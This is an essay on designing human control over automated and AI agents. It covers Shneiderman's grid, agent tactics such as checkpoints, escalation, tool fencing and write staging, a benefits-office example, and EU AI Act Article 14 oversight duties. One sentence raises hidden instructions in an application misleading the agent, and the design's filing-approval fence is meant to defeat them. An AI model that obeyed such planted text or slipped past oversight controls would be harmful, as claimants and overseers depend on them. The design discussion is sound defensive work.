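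*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026) combines three aspects of a user's involvement (delegation, consultation and collaboration) into one autonomy score. Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in a simulated beer supply chain, where each company orders stock from the next. More autonomy helped the companies nearer the source and harmed those nearer the customer, and overall it was only weakly linked to costs. They conclude that autonomy is independent of capability. The result suggests that more autonomy isn't always better, but it tests the claim of independence only indirectly, because a company's costs depend on its place in the chain as well as on its agent's ability.

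*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) separates competence from authority, much as Bradshaw and colleagues do, but defines autonomy more strictly. An agent is autonomous only if nobody retains authority over it, however well it can operate by itself. The thermostat, the rover and the coding agent therefore lack autonomy, even when they run for hours without anyone watching. The definition is useful for deciding who is answerable for a machine, but it doesn't help a designer choose between two products that both have an owner.

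Two axes may also be too few to describe what users want. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants made separate judgments about how much of the work an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved, how much the AI should lead, and who should make the important decisions. They also valued taking part in some activities for the experience itself. Someone planning a holiday might let an agent compare flights and make the bookings, but insist on approving every payment and want to spend an evening choosing the hotel. On the grid, approving payments and choosing the hotel would both count as human control, even though a button is enough for the approvals, while choosing the hotel requires the agent to leave some of the work to the user.

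## What a placement implies for the controls a design should offer

A placement on the grid describes a system, but a designer can't decide what to change from that description alone. The sensor-driven pain pump and the airbag are both high on automation and low on human control. Giving the patient more control would improve the pump, but giving the driver more control would not improve the airbag. The right choice also depends on the task, the machine and the people involved.

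### Five questions that select a region

Shneiderman mentions most of these premises in different parts of his paper but never combines them into a procedure. They amount to five questions.

| Question | Reason for more human control | Reason for less |
|---|---|---|
| How fast must someone act? | People have time to notice, think and respond | The event is over before anyone could respond |
| How bad are errors, and can anyone reverse them? | Errors do serious, lasting harm | Errors are small or easy to undo |
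| How well do designers understand the task? | Conditions vary in ways they can't foresee | Conditions are standard, and they know the right response |
| How reliable is the machine? | It fails often, or nobody has tested it enough | It has a long record of doing better than people |
| Do people value doing the task themselves? | They enjoy it or want to stay good at it | They want to be rid of it |

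The answers often conflict, so a designer can't just count them. An airbag error can kill someone, which is a reason for human control, but no driver could use that control in time. The designer therefore has to ask first whether people can act in time. If they can't, and the machine isn't reliable enough to act alone, no region of the grid is acceptable and the designer has to change the task. A stock exchange does this when it halts trading after a sudden fall in prices. The trading algorithms are as fast as before, but the halt gives people a few minutes to find out what went wrong.

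If people do have time and can easily undo a mistake, they need control after the computer acts. If they have time but can't easily undo a mistake, they need control before it acts.

A designer can't choose a region from the severity of errors alone. Shneiderman sorts applications by their consequences, from film and restaurant recommendations, through medical, legal and financial systems, to life-critical ones. Life-critical systems include both pacemakers, which must act alone, and aircraft, which need a skilled crew. The more harm errors could do, the stronger the evidence a designer needs for whichever region they choose.

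Whether people value doing the task, as pianists do, mostly affects how much of it to automate.

### Controls for high automation with high human control

People who use a capable machine for a task they still want to direct need to see what it is doing and be able to change it. Shneiderman's rules for such designs are the "Prometheus Principles", named after the Greek god who gave people fire:

- Consistent interfaces let users form, express and revise their intentions.
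- A continuous display shows the objects and actions that matter.
- Actions are quick, small and reversible.
- Feedback acknowledges each thing the user does.
- Progress indicators show how far the machine has got.
- Completion reports confirm that it has finished.

A design should also offer a preview, such as the live image on a phone camera, so that people can prevent mistakes. The HFES book review mentions Shneiderman's "predictive displays", which help a supervisor in a control centre.

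The six principles don't include a way to stop or overrule the machine, although Shneiderman praises both in his examples, such as a dishwasher that lets someone stop it to add a plate. The omission probably comes from the list's origin in direct manipulation, a style of interface in which people act on visible objects, for example by dragging a file into a folder. Little happens in such an interface until the user acts, so there is rarely anything to stop. An AI agent that works through forty steps while its user is away needs a stop control and an override in addition to the six principles.

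People also need to find the override quickly. Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Buttons Back*, partly blame the collision of the warship USS John S. McCain on touchscreen menus that hid the steering and throttle controls. They propose physical controls that can move by themselves. When home automation turns on a light, for example, the wall switch flips too, so its position always shows whether the light is on, and anyone can overrule the automation by flipping it back. This is still a design concept with early prototypes, and nobody has established that it works better than a screen.

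### Controls for the other regions

If a machine has to act alone, people must control it before and after it acts. Testing before release has to find the faults that nobody will be able to correct in use. Users also need to know that the automation exists and when it will act. Shneiderman makes this point about the 737 MAX by quoting IBM's warning that "imperceptible AI is not ethical AI".

Monitoring a machine in use matters because it can become unreliable after passing its tests. Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu outbreaks from people's searches, did well at first. But its programmers had not anticipated how much search algorithms and users' behaviour would change, and Google eventually stopped publishing its estimates.

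Someone should also be able to disable the machine. Many cars have a switch that turns off the passenger airbag so that a driver can safely put a rear-facing baby seat in front. The switch should require a deliberate act, because a driver who turned the airbag off by accident would leave the next adult passenger without one.

Where human control is high and automation is low, the result depends mostly on the person's skill, so training matters more than displays. Interlocks are necessary only where a likely mistake would do lasting harm. Shneiderman extends them to software as range checking, which rejects impermissible values. For example, a hospital form could reject a dose ten times the usual maximum.

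Interlocks can also be annoying, and his example is cars that lock their doors too often. A control that resists without fully blocking may be a good compromise. Goedicke and colleagues describe a button for connecting a generator to the power grid that becomes easier to press as the generator and grid synchronize. On some versions, the operator could override the resistance by pushing harder, which suits an action that is usually wrong but occasionally necessary.

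A device with little human control and little automation, like a clock or a drip bag, needs a fixed behaviour that suits everyone who relies on it. If no fixed behaviour does, as with patients whose pain varies, the designer should add human control, automation or both.

### Six tactics for AI agents

An AI agent acts through software tools, which gives designers further ways to restrain it. Safin and Balta describe six "architectural tactics" that move an agent along their axes of autonomy and agency. The last column lists each tactic's effect on Shneiderman's grid, inferred from the definitions.

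| Tactic | What the designer does | Effect on autonomy or agency | Likely effect on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Makes the agent pause at a fixed step until a person approves, corrects or rejects its work | Less autonomy at that step | More human control |
| Escalation | Has the agent pass a case to a person when it is unsure or outside its scope | Less autonomy in those cases | More human control and less automation in those cases |
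| Multi-agent delegation | Gives a person's sub-task to a second agent | More autonomy | More automation, usually with less human control |
| Tool provisioning | Adds or removes tools | More or less agency | More or less automation |
| Tool fencing | Limits what a tool can reach or which values it accepts | Less agency | Little change, unless the limit leaves work for a person |
| Write staging | Makes the agent write a draft before anything becomes official | Less agency (L4 instead of L5) until someone commits the draft | More human control, if a person can review the draft |

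A checkpoint applies regardless of how good the agent's work is, so an auditor knows where a person reviewed it. Escalation saves the reviewer's time but depends on the agent detecting its own uncertainty. If the agent is confident and wrong, the case goes through without review. An office that relies on escalation should therefore also check a random sample of the cases the agent did not escalate.

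With tool fencing, the tool itself rejects forbidden requests, like an interlock on a machine, so the limit holds even if the AI model doesn't follow its instructions. Provisioning is cruder, because it adds or removes the whole tool. A new tool increases agency only if it lets the agent achieve something new in the task at hand, which a second search engine might not.

Delegation is the only one of the six that always raises autonomy. Safin and Balta warn that it also makes errors harder to trace, so the records have to cover what passes between the agents.

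With write staging, people can reverse a mistake while the draft is pending. But if a program commits every draft a second later, no one has time to do so.

Designers can combine the tactics or replace one with another. In the public office whose agent sorts and emails documents, the designers considered a checkpoint before every email. They left it out of the final version because the classifier had become accurate enough, and had the agent escalate doubtful cases instead. Safin and Balta don't report the error rate or the threshold, so another office couldn't tell from this example when to do the same.

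The other example, a system that matches projects with public funding programmes, gives control to applicants. They check a summary of their project before the search begins. If the system can't determine whether they qualify for a programme, it shows the programme as unconfirmed and lets them judge.

### Filing a decision on unemployment benefit

Suppose a benefits office wants an AI agent to prepare and file decisions on unemployment benefit. The agent reads each application, looks up the applicant's employment records, works out what they are entitled to and drafts the decision. Filing the decision in the official register triggers a letter and, if the office grants the claim, the payments.

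The office has days to decide, so people have time to use their control. A wrong refusal could leave someone unable to pay the rent, and reversing it may take a formal appeal. The rules settle most cases, but not those involving a disputed dismissal or years of irregular work, and the agent is likely to be least reliable there. Case handlers may care about judging these harder cases well, but few would miss copying dates from one form to another. These answers favour high automation with high human control for the decision. Copying and looking things up can be highly automated with little human control.

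| Step | Controls | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Read the application | Each extracted fact appears beside the passage it came from, and the handler can correct it | Delegation to a reading agent |
| Look up employment records | The agent can read this applicant's records only, and can't change them | Provisioning and fencing |
| Work out the entitlement | The screen shows the rule and the calculation, and unclear cases go to the handler | Escalation |
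| Draft the decision | The draft stays in a pending file, where the handler can edit or discard it | Write staging |
| File the decision | The handler previews the exact record and letter, then approves or rejects them | Checkpoint |
| Follow up | The handler gets a completion report and can reopen the case, and a supervisor can stop the agent | None of the six |

The filing tool should accept a decision only if the handler has approved that exact draft. Hidden instructions in an application might then mislead the agent about a case, but they couldn't make it file a decision without that approval.

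Staging no longer helps once the handler approves the draft, because the decision is then official. The office therefore needs a quick way to correct its mistakes without waiting for the claimant to appeal.

Without the pending file and the checkpoint, the agent would do nearly the same share of the work but with less human control, so it would drop almost straight down on the grid. These controls take some of the handlers' time but reduce automation very little.

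### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, and this agent would count as high-risk. *Essential Services*, the European Commission's page of examples, classes a system that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit as high-risk, even if the recommendation goes to a case handler. A tool that only works out which official should assess an application is outside this category. A tool that summarises medical reports for a handler is exempt, but only because its task is narrow and the handler must review the relevant information.

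An office can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by adding a human checkpoint. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a form that gives its overseers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate".

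| What overseers must be able to do | In the benefits agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Error rates for each type of case, and a log of every step |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Nothing yet |
| Interpret its output correctly | The rule, the calculation and the source passages |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Editing, rejecting and reopening |
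| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | A stop control that leaves unfinished cases as drafts |

The comparison shows that none of the design's six tactics keeps handlers reading the drafts after months of correct ones. As with the employee who approves payments, the office could occasionally insert a deliberate error in a draft and tell handlers how many of these errors they caught. The software would refuse to file any draft containing a deliberate error.

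The design goes further than Article 14 by having a person approve each decision. Article 14 doesn't require this, except in remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control. Data protection law may still require a person to make the benefits decision.

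Article 14 also requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It treats autonomy as a single level, but the other two factors, risk and context of use, serve much the same purpose as the five questions. A designer therefore can't determine the legally required controls from a placement alone either.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online version of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, shows no amendments, but the article does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems in use before those dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems for public authorities must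 comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Designers have little official detail for now. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the only harmonised standard published so far for high-risk systems covers quality management. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explains only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on the requirements is to follow.

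### Whether to aim high on both axes

Shneiderman's claim that the upper right is "often" the goal holds for the benefits agent, because people have time to intervene, errors do lasting harm and some cases need judgment. Whether it holds for most tasks depends on what counts as a task. A modern car has many small automatic functions, such as fuel injection timing, that no driver wants to supervise. If each counts as a task, the lower right is probably the most common target. The claim is more convincing for consequential tasks that leave people time to intervene, which are also the tasks designers argue about.

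Even for these, some people would rather hand the whole task over. A press release from CHI 97, a 1997 conference on human-computer interaction, announced a debate between Shneiderman and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory. Maes would argue for intelligent software agents, and Shneiderman for interfaces that people operate directly. His side held that most people want "control and a sense of accomplishment". In one of their debates, Maes replied that she wouldn't repair a car engine even with a perfect interface.

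The example is awkward for Shneiderman because engine repair isn't simple or standard. Faults vary and diagnosis takes judgment, so his criteria favour high human control. But Maes can safely leave the repair to a mechanic who is competent and has to answer for bad work.

One reply is that Maes keeps control over what matters to her. She chooses the mechanic, agrees a price and can complain if the car still doesn't start. An agent that takes over a whole task should offer equivalent controls, such as a clear goal, a spending limit and a remedy for mistakes. This answers much of the objection, but some people won't want to set even a spending limit, and if the agent is reliable and its mistakes do little harm, a designer has no good reason to require one.

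A wish to delegate should also count for less when someone else bears the consequences. If a mechanic does poor work on Maes's car, Maes has to live with the result. A case handler might want to hand over every benefits decision, but the claimants would suffer from the errors. Safin and Balta cite research in which people saw decisions fully delegated to AI as less fair than decisions in which a person stayed involved, and trusted the responsible official less.

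### The cost of constant approval requests

Approval takes time, and people give each request less attention as the number grows. Suppose a case handler spends an entire eight-hour day reviewing an agent's work on 60 applications. One approval per application allows eight minutes for each. If the agent asked for approval at all six steps, the handler would get 360 requests and have 80 seconds for each. Safin and Balta warn that escalating too often or too vaguely also erodes users' trust in the system. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a speaker who complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

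A simple calculation shows when a check is worth its cost. Let p be the chance that the agent makes a mistake, q the chance that the reviewer catches it, L the loss it would cause and c the cost of the review. The check pays for itself if

p × q × L > c

Suppose the agent gets one decision in 50 wrong, the handler catches 60% of the mistakes, and each mistake costs €2,000. The check then saves 0.02 × 0.6 × €2,000 = €24 per decision, well above the €6 or so that eight minutes of the handler's time might cost. If the agent improves to one mistake in 500, the saving falls to €2.40 and the check costs more than it saves. An inattentive handler also reduces the saving by catching fewer mistakes.

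These numbers are invented, and money is a poor measure of the harm a wrong refusal does to someone. The office might therefore keep the checkpoint for refusals and only spot-check routine grants. A wrong grant can also hurt the claimant, though, if the office later demands the money back.

Frequent approval requests are a bad way to provide human control. A designer can keep human control high by asking for approval only before actions that are serious and hard to reverse, and by making everything else easy to see and correct. In the benefits agent, fencing and staging make five of the six possible requests unnecessary, because nothing the agent does before filing is hard to undo. The handler can still look at any step and change it.

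### When supervision makes work less meaningful

A person can have the final say over a machine's work and still find that their job has become worse. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl illustrate this with an imaginary typewriter that writes by itself. An author can edit what it produces, but "editing is not writing", so the author has a different job and may not feel responsible for the book. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl object that Shneiderman's framework addresses only people's need for autonomy, and they cite a list of what makes work meaningful that also includes purpose, social relationships, using and developing skills, and recognition.

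The case handlers risk the same loss. They can reject any draft, but if they spend all day approving drafts, they no longer practise the judgment that made them good at the job. The grid doesn't show this, because their control over each decision is as high as before.

Shneiderman could reply that his region of human mastery exists for work people want to do themselves. That helps with piano playing, but a benefits office can't go back to processing every application by hand just because its staff would enjoy the harder ones. It can instead have the agent do the copying and straightforward calculations while handlers interview claimants and decide disputed cases from the start. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl likewise favour dividing tasks according to people's psychological needs as well as performance. They cite prototypes that do this, including one for automated vehicles, but admit that how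 to make such work meaningful remains largely unexplored.

In disputed cases, the handler could also record a judgment before seeing the agent's draft, and the software could then show any difference between the two. This would keep the handler in practice at judging cases and prevent them from simply agreeing with the draft. It would take longer than approving a draft, so the office would save less time than it had hoped.
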